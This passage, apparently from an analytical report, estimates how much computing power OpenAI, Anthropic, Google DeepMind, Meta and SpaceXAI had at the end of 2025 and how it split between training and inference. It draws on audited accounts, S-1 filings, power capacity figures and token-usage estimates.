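The earlier documents also led Zitron to underestimate OpenAI's revenue. They listed Microsoft's receipts from its 20 per cent share of that revenue, and Zitron divided these by 0.2 to get at least $4.33 billion for the first nine months of 2025. He doubted that OpenAI could reach $13 billion for the year, but the audited figure was $13.07 billion. The Decoder explains that Microsoft also pays OpenAI about a fifth of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models. The leaked figures were net of these payments, so dividing them by 0.2 gives only a minimum. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post, criticises Zitron for treating other reports of OpenAI's revenue as inflated.

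For 2024, the Azure figure of $3.77 billion almost equals audited cost of revenue plus sales and marketing, which total $3.76 billion. The match is at least partly a coincidence, because those two lines also contain salaries, advertising and perhaps Microsoft's revenue share. The audited lines do suggest that Epoch AI's $1.8 billion was too low. Sales and marketing came to $1.11 billion, about $800 million more than the early press figure. If that difference was compute for free users, and all cost of revenue was inference, OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion on inference in 2024. Research would still have taken 59 per cent of its compute spending.

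OpenAI's IPO filing could resolve much of this, but it is not public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* covers the draft the company submitted to the US securities regulator in June 2026. Sam Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, published on 1 December 2026, puts the listing in the first half of 2027.

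### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is public. A company must register an S-1 before selling shares on a US exchange. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports this expense for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion.

That total combines research and serving. Sacra warns that it includes spending on more than customers' requests, so comparing it with revenue does not give a gross margin. A note to the accounts that divided the total by purpose would give the split directly, and an estimator should look for one before deriving anything from the total.

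Even without a split between training and inference, Anthropic's total computing expense limits how much it could have spent on inference. If the company had spent all $8.945 billion on serving users and had no other direct costs, its gross margin would have been 45 per cent. Some of the money went to research, so the margin on serving must have been higher. Applying the 40 per cent margin from 2025 would give $9.8 billion for inference, more than the company spent on all its computing.

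Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from the news site The Information, gives a much higher margin. If this is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving all users in the first half of 2026, inference cost 15 per cent of $16.286 billion, or about $2.4 billion. But the margin could instead cover a single quarter, one product, or only paying customers. OpenAI's two possible margins for 2025 show how much leaving out free users can matter. The table gives the training–inference split for several margins on serving.

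| Margin on serving all users | Inference ($ billion) | Rest of the line ($ billion) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.4 | 6.5 | 27% |
| 70% | 4.9 | 4.1 | 55% |
| 60% | 6.5 | 2.4 | 73% |
| 45% | 8.9 | 0 | 100% |

If the margin were 70 per cent instead of 85, the inference cost would double and make up more than half of the line. Until an estimator confirms what the 85 per cent measures, the $2.4 billion figure is conditional, and the filing supports only the maximum of $8.9 billion.

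Amendments to the filing have added newer figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first amendment, from 2 November, which extended the accounts to the end of September. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, and Sacra gives compute and infrastructure costs as $9.863 billion. The ratio of revenue to these costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, so a margin based on the first half may be too high for later months. Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by 17 November, so an estimate should name the version it uses.

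The filing also provides a check on Epoch AI's total for 2025. Sacra reports $4.381 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of that year. Epoch AI's full-year total was $6.8 billion, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That falls between the average of about $1.5 billion for the earlier quarters of 2025 and the roughly $3.4 billion that the filing's figures imply for the first quarter of 2026. This comparison supports the total but does not test how Epoch AI divided it.

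### Sales through cloud companies

Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which keep part of the price. A developer can book such sales gross, counting everything the customer paid as revenue, or net, counting only what the cloud company passes on. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the filing became public, describes Anthropic as booking these sales gross and recording the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing expense.

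The revenue and gross margin used to estimate inference spending have to come from the same set of accounts. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the customer costs the developer $30. If the developer books the sale gross, it reports revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 70 per cent, because it counts the $20 as a marketing cost. If it books the sale net, it reports revenue of $80 and a margin of 62.5 per cent. Either pair of figures implies the correct $30 of inference spending, but applying the 70 per cent margin to $80 gives $24, and applying the 62.5 per cent margin to $100 gives $37.50.

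Booking revenue gross also makes Anthropic's gross margin look higher than that of a rival that books net, even if both use the same chips to serve the same customers. The cloud companies' commissions are neither inference nor research costs, so anyone counting part of Anthropic's sales and marketing expense as compute for free users would first have to subtract the commissions.

The difference is larger when the cloud company runs the model itself. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers and pays OpenAI about 20 per cent of the revenue. If OpenAI books only the money it receives, $100 of sales adds about $20 to its revenue and nothing to its inference costs. The cost of running the models for those customers is in Microsoft's accounts, where an outsider could not separate it from the cost of everything else Microsoft runs.

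### Prepaid capacity and credits

A developer may pay for chips long before it uses them. If it pays $12 billion in January for three years of capacity, its cash falls by $12 billion at once, but it records an expense of about $4 billion a year. Dividing the cash payment between research and inference would triple the estimate of computing power for the first year and leave none for the next two. The annual expense is also an imperfect measure of use, because it normally includes the cost of idle reserved chips, and the company has to decide which line of its accounts that cost goes in.

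Developers can also obtain computing power without paying cash. A person familiar with OpenAI's accounts told the Financial Times that the company's 2025 loss was $8 billion after removing non-cash items, including staff shares and computing credits from Microsoft. The operating loss was $20.9 billion. Share awards account for $6 billion of the $12.9 billion difference, which leaves nearly $7 billion of other non-cash costs, some of which must be credits. An estimate based on cash spending would miss the computing power obtained with those credits.

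Commitments are an even weaker guide to current use. Rijo reports that Anthropic had agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would last almost 23 years. The total is based on what Anthropic expects to need, and the company can decide much later how to divide the chips between training and inference.

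Suppliers' filings sometimes reveal individual contracts. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters, and that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, this comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure line for the third quarter. Google and Amazon have larger agreements with Anthropic but include them only in company-wide totals. Even the SpaceX contract doesn't specify whether the capacity is for training or inference, so it helps to check the total but not the split.

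### Why equal spending can buy unequal compute

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. It said the short-term compute cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year commitments. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 78 per cent from the second quarter to the third. If short-term compute cost 50 per cent more than multi-year compute, and Anthropic bought none of it in the second quarter, the amount of computing power rose by only 48 per cent.

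The price difference can also distort the split. If a developer spends $5 billion on short-term chips to serve a surge of customers and $5 billion on long-term chips for research, its accounts show an even split. But if the short-term chips cost 50 per cent more for the same computing power, inference has only 40 per cent of the total. The accounts understate inference's share if the developer instead rents short-term chips for a training run and serves its customers with chips from older contracts.

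Converting dollars into chips requires a price per chip-hour. If OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference and $10.6 billion on research in 2025, it could have rented about 1.1 million H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour. That number of chips is a plausible average for the year, because the fleet's power use implies 1.7 million H100-equivalents by December. At $1.50 per chip-hour, OpenAI could have rented nearly 1.5 million, and at $3, about 740,000.

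## Estimating compute from chips and electric power

Researchers can estimate a developer's computing power from its electric power without knowing what the developer paid per chip-hour. Each type of chip draws a roughly known amount of power, so a fleet's gigawatts and mix of chips are enough to estimate how many chips it has. Epoch AI has estimated the fleets of five developers, using power figures where they exist and weaker evidence otherwise. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the full calculations for the end of 2025.

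### OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its power capacity over several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Friar, the company's finance chief, did not specify whether these figures are for IT power (the most that the servers and networking equipment draw) or for the whole site, which also includes cooling and conversion losses. A site can need 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its IT equipment.

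Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity a range, repeatedly draws a random value from every range, and calculates a fleet from each set of values. The table shows the median of each quantity and the interval containing the middle 90 per cent of the draws.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published power | 1,900 MW | – |
| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Adjustment in case the figure is whole-site power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
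| Adjustment for other errors in the figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between the sale of a chip and its first use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| IT power per watt of server power | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| Fleet in H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The whole-site adjustment is small at the median because Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If OpenAI meant whole-site power, the fleet could have been as small as about 1 million H100-equivalents.

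The mix of chips matters almost as much. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, takes about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the H100's rated speed, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. A 1,950-megawatt fleet would therefore provide 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it were all H100s and 2.4 million if all GB200s.

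OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the company keeps its chips for several years and that the chips it adds each year match what Nvidia was selling at the time. The delay between Nvidia selling a chip and OpenAI adding it matters because Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. With a one-quarter delay, the chips OpenAI added in 2025 are those Nvidia sold between October 2024 and September 2025. A longer delay means more H100s and fewer Blackwells. OpenAI added about 1,300 megawatts that year, and each tenth of that power used for H100s instead of GB200s would lower the total by about 68,000 H100-equivalents.

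Newer chips also explain why OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its electricity supply. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the ends of 2023 and 2025, while electricity supply grew 9.5-fold. The published starting figure of 0.2 gigawatts, if rounded, could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which alone would put the growth in electricity supply between 7.6-fold and 12.7-fold.

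Only capacity that is already running belongs in this calculation. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a commitment to "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and the company has told investors that it plans 30 gigawatts by 2030. Using the 10-gigawatt figure for the fleet at the end of 2025 would overstate the fleet's capacity fivefold.

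### The check against spending

OpenAI's reported bills for cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, allow a second estimate. A year's bill reflects the average fleet over the year, which for a fast-growing company is much smaller than the fleet in December. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $24.5 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per chip-hour, this gives:

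$24.5 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.64 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI gets the same median from a fuller version of the calculation, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median is only 6 per cent below the estimate from power.

The agreement between the power and spending estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two aren't independent. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier Epoch AI essay, interprets OpenAI's figures as IT power partly because that fits the spending estimate better.

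The two methods also disagree about the end of 2024, when the spending method puts the fleet at 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method at 384,000. The intervals overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI published its capacity directly, while the spending method requires a guess about how fast bills were rising at the turn of the year. The gap affects projections, because the fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power estimates but 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. At those rates, it would reach 7.9 million or 5.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

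Spending is a less reliable guide to compute in 2026 because some prices have risen so much. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips. These are probably Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s and the price about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Converting the same payment at $1.70 per hour would give about 740,000 H100-equivalents.

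Nvidia's annual report supports the estimate only loosely. Nvidia wrote that a "meaningful amount" of its revenue came, through cloud providers, from one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so OpenAI would have been using up to 13 per cent of them.

### Anthropic's power, as estimated by a rival

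The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it in an April memo to investors, when both companies were preparing to sell shares, and that the memo described Anthropic as short of computing power. Kim reviewed the memo and, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, describes the Anthropic numbers as OpenAI's own estimates.

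OpenAI had a reason to give a low estimate of Anthropic's power capacity. It expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, whereas some third parties expected 5 to 6, according to Epoch AI's essay. The model for 2025 uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts to allow for errors in either direction.

Anthropic also uses a more varied set of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of its power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, which provide about 980. This gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the median by only 15 per cent.

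The bigger difficulty is that Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 per cent of what OpenAI spent, yet had 74 per cent as much power as OpenAI. If Anthropic's spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion in 2024, it would have reached about $10.7 billion a year by December. To rent 1.19 million H100-equivalents with that, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03 per hour for each, much less than OpenAI.

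Anthropic probably paid less, because Trainium2 chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's. Its spending may also have risen late in the year. The accounts in its share filing imply compute and infrastructure costs of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $13.6 billion a year, which would work out to a more ordinary $1.30 per hour. Cheaper chips and late growth could therefore explain most of the mismatch even if OpenAI's memo is correct, though the two companies may also count costs or power differently.

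Evidence about particular sites makes a very low figure unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. Another 200,000 H100-equivalents in Mississippi were probably Anthropic's too. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips. At their rated speed, a million of them are about 660,000 H100-equivalents, not counting anything Anthropic rents from Google or any of its Nvidia chips.

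Revenue is a poor substitute for such evidence. Friar points out that OpenAI's revenue has tracked its computing power, and the ratio works out to roughly $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt in each of the three years. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later. At OpenAI's ratio, Anthropic's capacity would have risen from 0.9 to 3 gigawatts in one quarter.

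### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI starts from the chips that the parent company owns, removes those not yet installed, and estimates the laboratory's share of the rest. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The cloud half includes business customers' use of Gemini, and Epoch AI assigns 35 per cent of it to DeepMind, along with 57 per cent of the other half:

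3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100-equivalents

The 50 per cent comes from Google, which did not say whether it was dividing chips, power or money. The other two shares are informed guesses. SemiAnalysis has estimated that training for DeepMind alone takes about 40 per cent of Google's computing power. If so, that would leave only 10 per cent outside the cloud business for the Gemini app, AI answers in Search, advertising, translation and maps, which seems too little. Either SemiAnalysis's estimate is too high or Google's 50 per cent is a share of something other than computing power.

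Alphabet, Google's parent, also reports a cost line that consists mainly of shared AI research. It was $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind's research fleet was therefore probably comparable to OpenAI's, or larger because Google does not pay a cloud company's profit margin on its own chips.

Meta's case is similar, except that its AI laboratory shares chips with the recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory uses 52 per cent of Meta's roughly 1.72 million H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 33 to 80 per cent that it calls "vibe-sy". It then adds about 90,000 H100-equivalents that Meta rents from cloud companies.

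Meta's one relevant statement hardly narrows the estimate of how its AI spending is split between recommendation and its laboratory. The company said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommendation but also ordinary servers and buildings. If 51 per cent of capital spending went to the core business, and 30 per cent of the total had nothing to do with AI, recommendation could have received as little as 21 per cent. That would leave 49 per cent of the total, or 70 per cent of the AI spending, for the laboratory.

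SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest of the five to measure because most of its chips were at two known data-centre sites in Memphis. Company statements and satellite images indicate that these sites held 554,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for other sites and rented capacity.

| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
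| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Meaning of the power figure, mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | When new chips came into use |

Epoch AI's launch article gives SpaceXAI a slightly lower median of 615,000. The intervals are too wide to rank OpenAI and DeepMind. They also understate the uncertainty for DeepMind and Meta, because the input ranges are partly guesses.

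These fleets have changed a great deal since. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which moved about 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without adding any chips. Combining an old figure for SpaceXAI with a new one for Anthropic would count them twice.

### Models that run on partners' clouds

Cloud companies use some of their computing power to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Estimates of demand should include this computing power in the developers' totals. The developers may be unable to move it to research, however, so estimates of how much they could use for research may need to exclude it.

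Epoch AI's estimate follows each company's accounts. Anthropic pays for this computing power, so the estimate includes it, at roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the computing power Microsoft used, so the estimate probably leaves it out. Counting Microsoft's share might have added up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's fleet, and the May essay allowed for as much as 50 per cent.

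The totals in the table above are therefore not directly comparable. In the table, Anthropic's fleet is 68 per cent of OpenAI's. The ratio falls to 55 per cent if partner clouds are included for both companies, assuming 25 per cent for OpenAI, and to 62 per cent if they are excluded for both.

Whether to count partners' chips as OpenAI's matters more for an estimate of inference, since partners use these chips almost entirely to serve customers. If half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents (870,000) served users, another 435,000 at Microsoft would raise the total serving OpenAI's models by half. In April 2026 the two companies renegotiated their agreement, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from these services. That weakens the case for counting the chips as OpenAI's, but they still run its models.

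### Why the size of a fleet does not give the split

An estimate of a company's chip fleet sets an upper limit on the compute it could use for inference. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have used at most about 1.7 million H100-equivalents to serve users, or about 2.2 million at the top of the interval, not counting chips at partners. We can use this limit to rule out token estimates that are too high. With 200 billion active parameters and 5 per cent utilisation, processing two quadrillion tokens a month would take about 3 million H100-equivalents, which exceeds even the top of the interval.

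OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of power limits how much inference it can run, but is consistent with any split of compute between inference and other uses. Epoch AI's chip count includes every available chip, even idle ones. Epoch AI bases its roughly even split for OpenAI in 2025 on reported spending, so that split isn't an independent check on estimates from financial accounts.

The evidence on how Anthropic splits its compute between inference and R&D also comes from spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If a dollar bought the same computing power for both uses, a third of the estimated total computing power of Anthropic's chips is a rough maximum for inference.

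Even a direct measurement of how OpenAI divides its electric power between research and inference would not show how it divides its computing power, because some chips provide more computing power per watt than others. Friar writes that OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. If research and inference each had half of the 1,950 megawatts, with all the GB200s in research and all the H100s in inference, research would have 64 per cent of the H100-equivalents.

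### Frontier developers' share of the world's computing power

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million in all, but many were still in warehouses or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

With a one-quarter delay, the five developers used about 38 per cent of the world's running AI chips. With a two-quarter delay, their total is about 5.7 million and their share is 47 per cent. These figures account for the longer delay also reducing the number of chips running at Google and Meta; ignoring that would overstate the share at 51 per cent. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five developers probably used less than half therefore holds in both cases, though only narrowly in the second. OpenAI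 alone used 10 to 15 per cent.

In April, Epoch AI corrected its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice (*Changelog*, 2026). An error of that size changes the five developers' share by about two percentage points, much less than the uncertainty about installation.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These shares are by owner rather than user, so the 71 per cent includes much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

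Nobody has published a full account of the other 10 million or so H100-equivalents. Google and Meta had about 2.7 million running outside their AI laboratories, for recommendation, other products and cloud customers, but Anthropic rented some of Google's, so not all of these belong to the 10 million. At least 7 million were elsewhere. Epoch AI lists as likely uses the language models of smaller developers, open-weight models run by companies, and models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, on an unknown scale. Anyone estimating worldwide inference has to guess what these chips do, and that guess could easily affect the result more than the details of OpenAI's fleet.

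OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 per cent of the running total, and their share is probably rising. If their fleets quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, as in an illustration in the same essay, their share would reach about 43 per cent by the end of 2028. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst interviewed in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), expects an even larger share because the two companies earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else.

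All these shares are about a year old, and the supply of chips has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

### Older ratios for whole fleets

Google, Meta and Nvidia have each published a figure that separates inference from training across many products or customers. All three figures date from before 2025, and each company measured something different.

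| Company | Share for inference | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 60% | Energy used for machine learning, 2019–2021 |
| Meta | 70% | Power capacity for AI, with 10% for experiments and 20% for training, published in 2022 |
| Nvidia | About 40% | Its own estimate of data-centre revenue over a year, given in February 2024 |

Inference can have a smaller share of a company's energy use than of its capacity, because capacity includes machines kept available for busy hours. Suppose a company gives 70 megawatts of capacity to inference and 30 to research. If the inference machines draw half of their maximum power on average and the research machines draw 90 per cent, inference has 70 per cent of the capacity but uses only 56 per cent of the energy. Google and Meta could therefore have divided their fleets similarly even though they reported different shares.

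Nvidia's figure covers a year's sales, not the chips already in use. The company also had to estimate how its customers used the chips they bought.

The Google and Meta ratios also predate the mass use of chatbots. If Meta's 70 per cent share held for OpenAI at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have been using 1.2 million H100-equivalents for inference, about 350,000 more than under an even split.

Nvidia raised its estimate to more than 40 per cent in August 2024. The newer statements from Google and Meta in Epoch AI's model do not update the old ratios, because they divide chips or spending by line of business. Google's cloud customers both train and run models, and Meta trains and runs its recommendation models, so neither statement separates training from inference.

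## Combining estimates and judging a published figure

Enough public evidence exists to estimate OpenAI's inference compute at the end of 2025 in two ways, from the chips it had for serving users and from the chips its users' requests needed. If both estimates are right, the supply of chips should be somewhat larger than the demand, because a service keeps some capacity spare.

### OpenAI's supply and demand

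OpenAI's fleet was about 1.74 million H100-equivalents when estimated from its power capacity, or 1.64 million when estimated from its spending. If half the fleet served inference, that would be 870,000 or 820,000 H100-equivalents. The readings of OpenAI's accounts that put inference at 34 to 45 per cent of compute spending would lower the 870,000 to between 590,000 and 780,000.

The demand estimate starts with the number of users. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives ChatGPT 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and over 900 million in February 2026, so 850 million is a reasonable central value. Each user sent an average of 26 messages a week in mid-2025, and the average had probably risen by December. OpenAI found that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. Epoch AI extrapolated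 the mid-2025 growth to about 4 billion messages a day by September, or 35 a week for each of 800 million users. The table uses 30 messages a week per user, which is between the two averages.

The central value for tokens per message is 4,000, as Epoch AI assumed. The low value is 1,000, with 500 tokens for the answer, as in an earlier Epoch AI estimate of ChatGPT's energy use, and 500 for everything the model reads. OpenAI's API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and more than 15 billion at some point in 2026. The ranges for active parameters and utilisation are those Epoch AI used for GPT-5.

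| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | 850 million | 900 million |
| Messages per user per week | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Tokens per message | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| ChatGPT tokens a day | 2.3 trillion | 14.6 trillion | 51.4 trillion |
| API tokens a minute | 6 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion |
| API tokens a day | 8.6 trillion | 11.5 trillion | 17.3 trillion |
| All tokens a day | 10.9 trillion | 26.1 trillion | 68.7 trillion |
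| Active parameters | 50 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |
| Utilisation | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| H100-equivalents needed | 21,000 | 302,000 | 4.8 million |

In the central case, 26.1 trillion tokens a day is 302 million a second, and each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations:

302 million × 2 × 10^11 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.1) ≈ 302,000 H100-equivalents

That is about a third of the 870,000 on the supply side, which leaves some 570,000 H100-equivalents to explain.

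### What could fill the gap

Spare capacity could account for a large part of it. If traffic at the busiest hour is twice the average, OpenAI needs about 600,000 H100-equivalents to serve the central case. This allowance is needed only if the utilisation figure was measured on busy machines, as in benchmarks, because an average over the whole day already includes the quiet hours.

Long reasoning would also raise demand. If 5 per cent of messages took 50,000 tokens each and the rest took 4,000, the average would rise to 6,300 tokens and the central case to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The table leaves out images and video, but they would have to occupy two thirds of OpenAI's serving chips to explain the gap on their own, which seems too much.

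The user count already includes free users, so they can't explain why the demand estimate falls short of the supply estimate. But leaving them out of the supply estimate would hide the shortfall. An estimator who took the inference bill to be the $4.5 billion spent on paying users, rather than the full $8.8 billion, and scaled down the chip count to match, would get 445,000 H100-equivalents for inference and think the two estimates nearly agreed.

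Internal use matters if the supply figure counts every run of a model as inference. If OpenAI's own researchers used a tenth of the fleet to run models, another 174,000 H100-equivalents would count as inference without serving any customer messages.

An input may also be wrong. Doubling the active parameters to 200 billion, or halving utilisation to 5 per cent, would double the central case. But if half of the API tokens were cached and took almost no arithmetic, demand would fall to about 235,000.

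Supply is 2.9 times the central estimate of demand. Three errors that each made the demand estimate 30 per cent too low would together produce that gap. It is therefore not evidence of a large hidden use of chips, though a thirtyfold gap would be.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison in October 2025. It calculated that OpenAI could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. Its estimate from usage was about 20 trillion, which is also below the geometric mean of the chip-based range, about 32 trillion. Part of the difference came from the API. Epoch AI assumed that the API added a quarter to ChatGPT's tokens, or 4 trillion a day, but OpenAI announced 8.6 trillion that month. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into one with a median of 19 trillion. A single estimate is convenient, but it doesn't show how far apart the two estimates are, so it's better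 to report both as well.

### Ranges that multiply

The high case in the table is more than 200 times the low one. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because each case sets every input to its extreme in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, high values for some will usually offset low values for others.

A simple rule gives a more realistic range. Divide the high value of each input by its low value, take the natural logarithm, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. The rule works when each range covers the same probability, such as 90 per cent, and when being too high by some factor is about as likely as being too low by the same factor. Active parameters and utilisation each have a sixfold range. The token total has a range of about fourfold once its own inputs have been through the same treatment:

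√[(ln 4)² + (ln 6)² + (ln 6)²] ≈ 2.9

The exponential of 2.9 is about 18, so the overall range is 18-fold, or roughly 70,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents around the central case.

Correlation between inputs can widen the range of an estimate. A developer with a very large model may also run it at low utilisation, and both raise the number of chips it needs. With a correlation of 0.5 between them (0 means no connection and 1 means they always move together), the range widens from 18-fold to about 30-fold. With a correlation of 1, it is 47-fold. Correlation can also narrow the range. Long agent sessions, for instance, raise the number of tokens per message, but many of those tokens are cached and need little compute.

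Epoch AI's model of Google DeepMind assumes a correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing and its share of the company's internal computing. Sampling the two shares independently would have made the interval for DeepMind's fleet too narrow.

On the supply side, the interval for OpenAI's entire fleet is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. With an inference share between 35 and 55 per cent, the same rule gives roughly 500,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents for inference. The demand range contains that whole interval, so the supply estimate is more useful, and the demand estimate is useful only for detecting large errors. The high demand case needs 4.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the top of the fleet interval, so its high values cannot all be true together.

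### Estimates that share a source

Agreement between two estimates is weak evidence that they are right if the same mistake could affect both. Averaging two independent estimates, each uncertain by 40 per cent, reduces the uncertainty to about 28 per cent. If both come from one leaked document, averaging leaves the uncertainty at 40 per cent.

Epoch AI traces its 2024 figures for OpenAI's finances to reports in The Information and The New York Times, so a writer who cites all three may be relying on only one set of company documents. For 2025, TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors both repeat figures from the audited accounts that Zitron published. The Financial Times' confirmation is good evidence that the accounts are genuine, but it does not show how OpenAI classified the cost of free users.

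Some estimates look like new measurements and are really fractions of old ones. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's inference spending between August and December 2025 at $4 billion. They got this by taking the estimate for the whole year and assigning those months a share equal to their share of revenue:

$8.8 billion × ($6 billion ÷ $13.1 billion) ≈ $4 billion

The result is useful for judging whether GPT-5 made money, but it can't confirm the $8.8 billion. The usage figures overlap in the same way. The 25.7 weekly messages per user reported by Panto, a software company's blog, come from the same OpenAI study as the 26 used earlier, and Epoch AI got its 4 billion daily messages by extending that study's growth rate.

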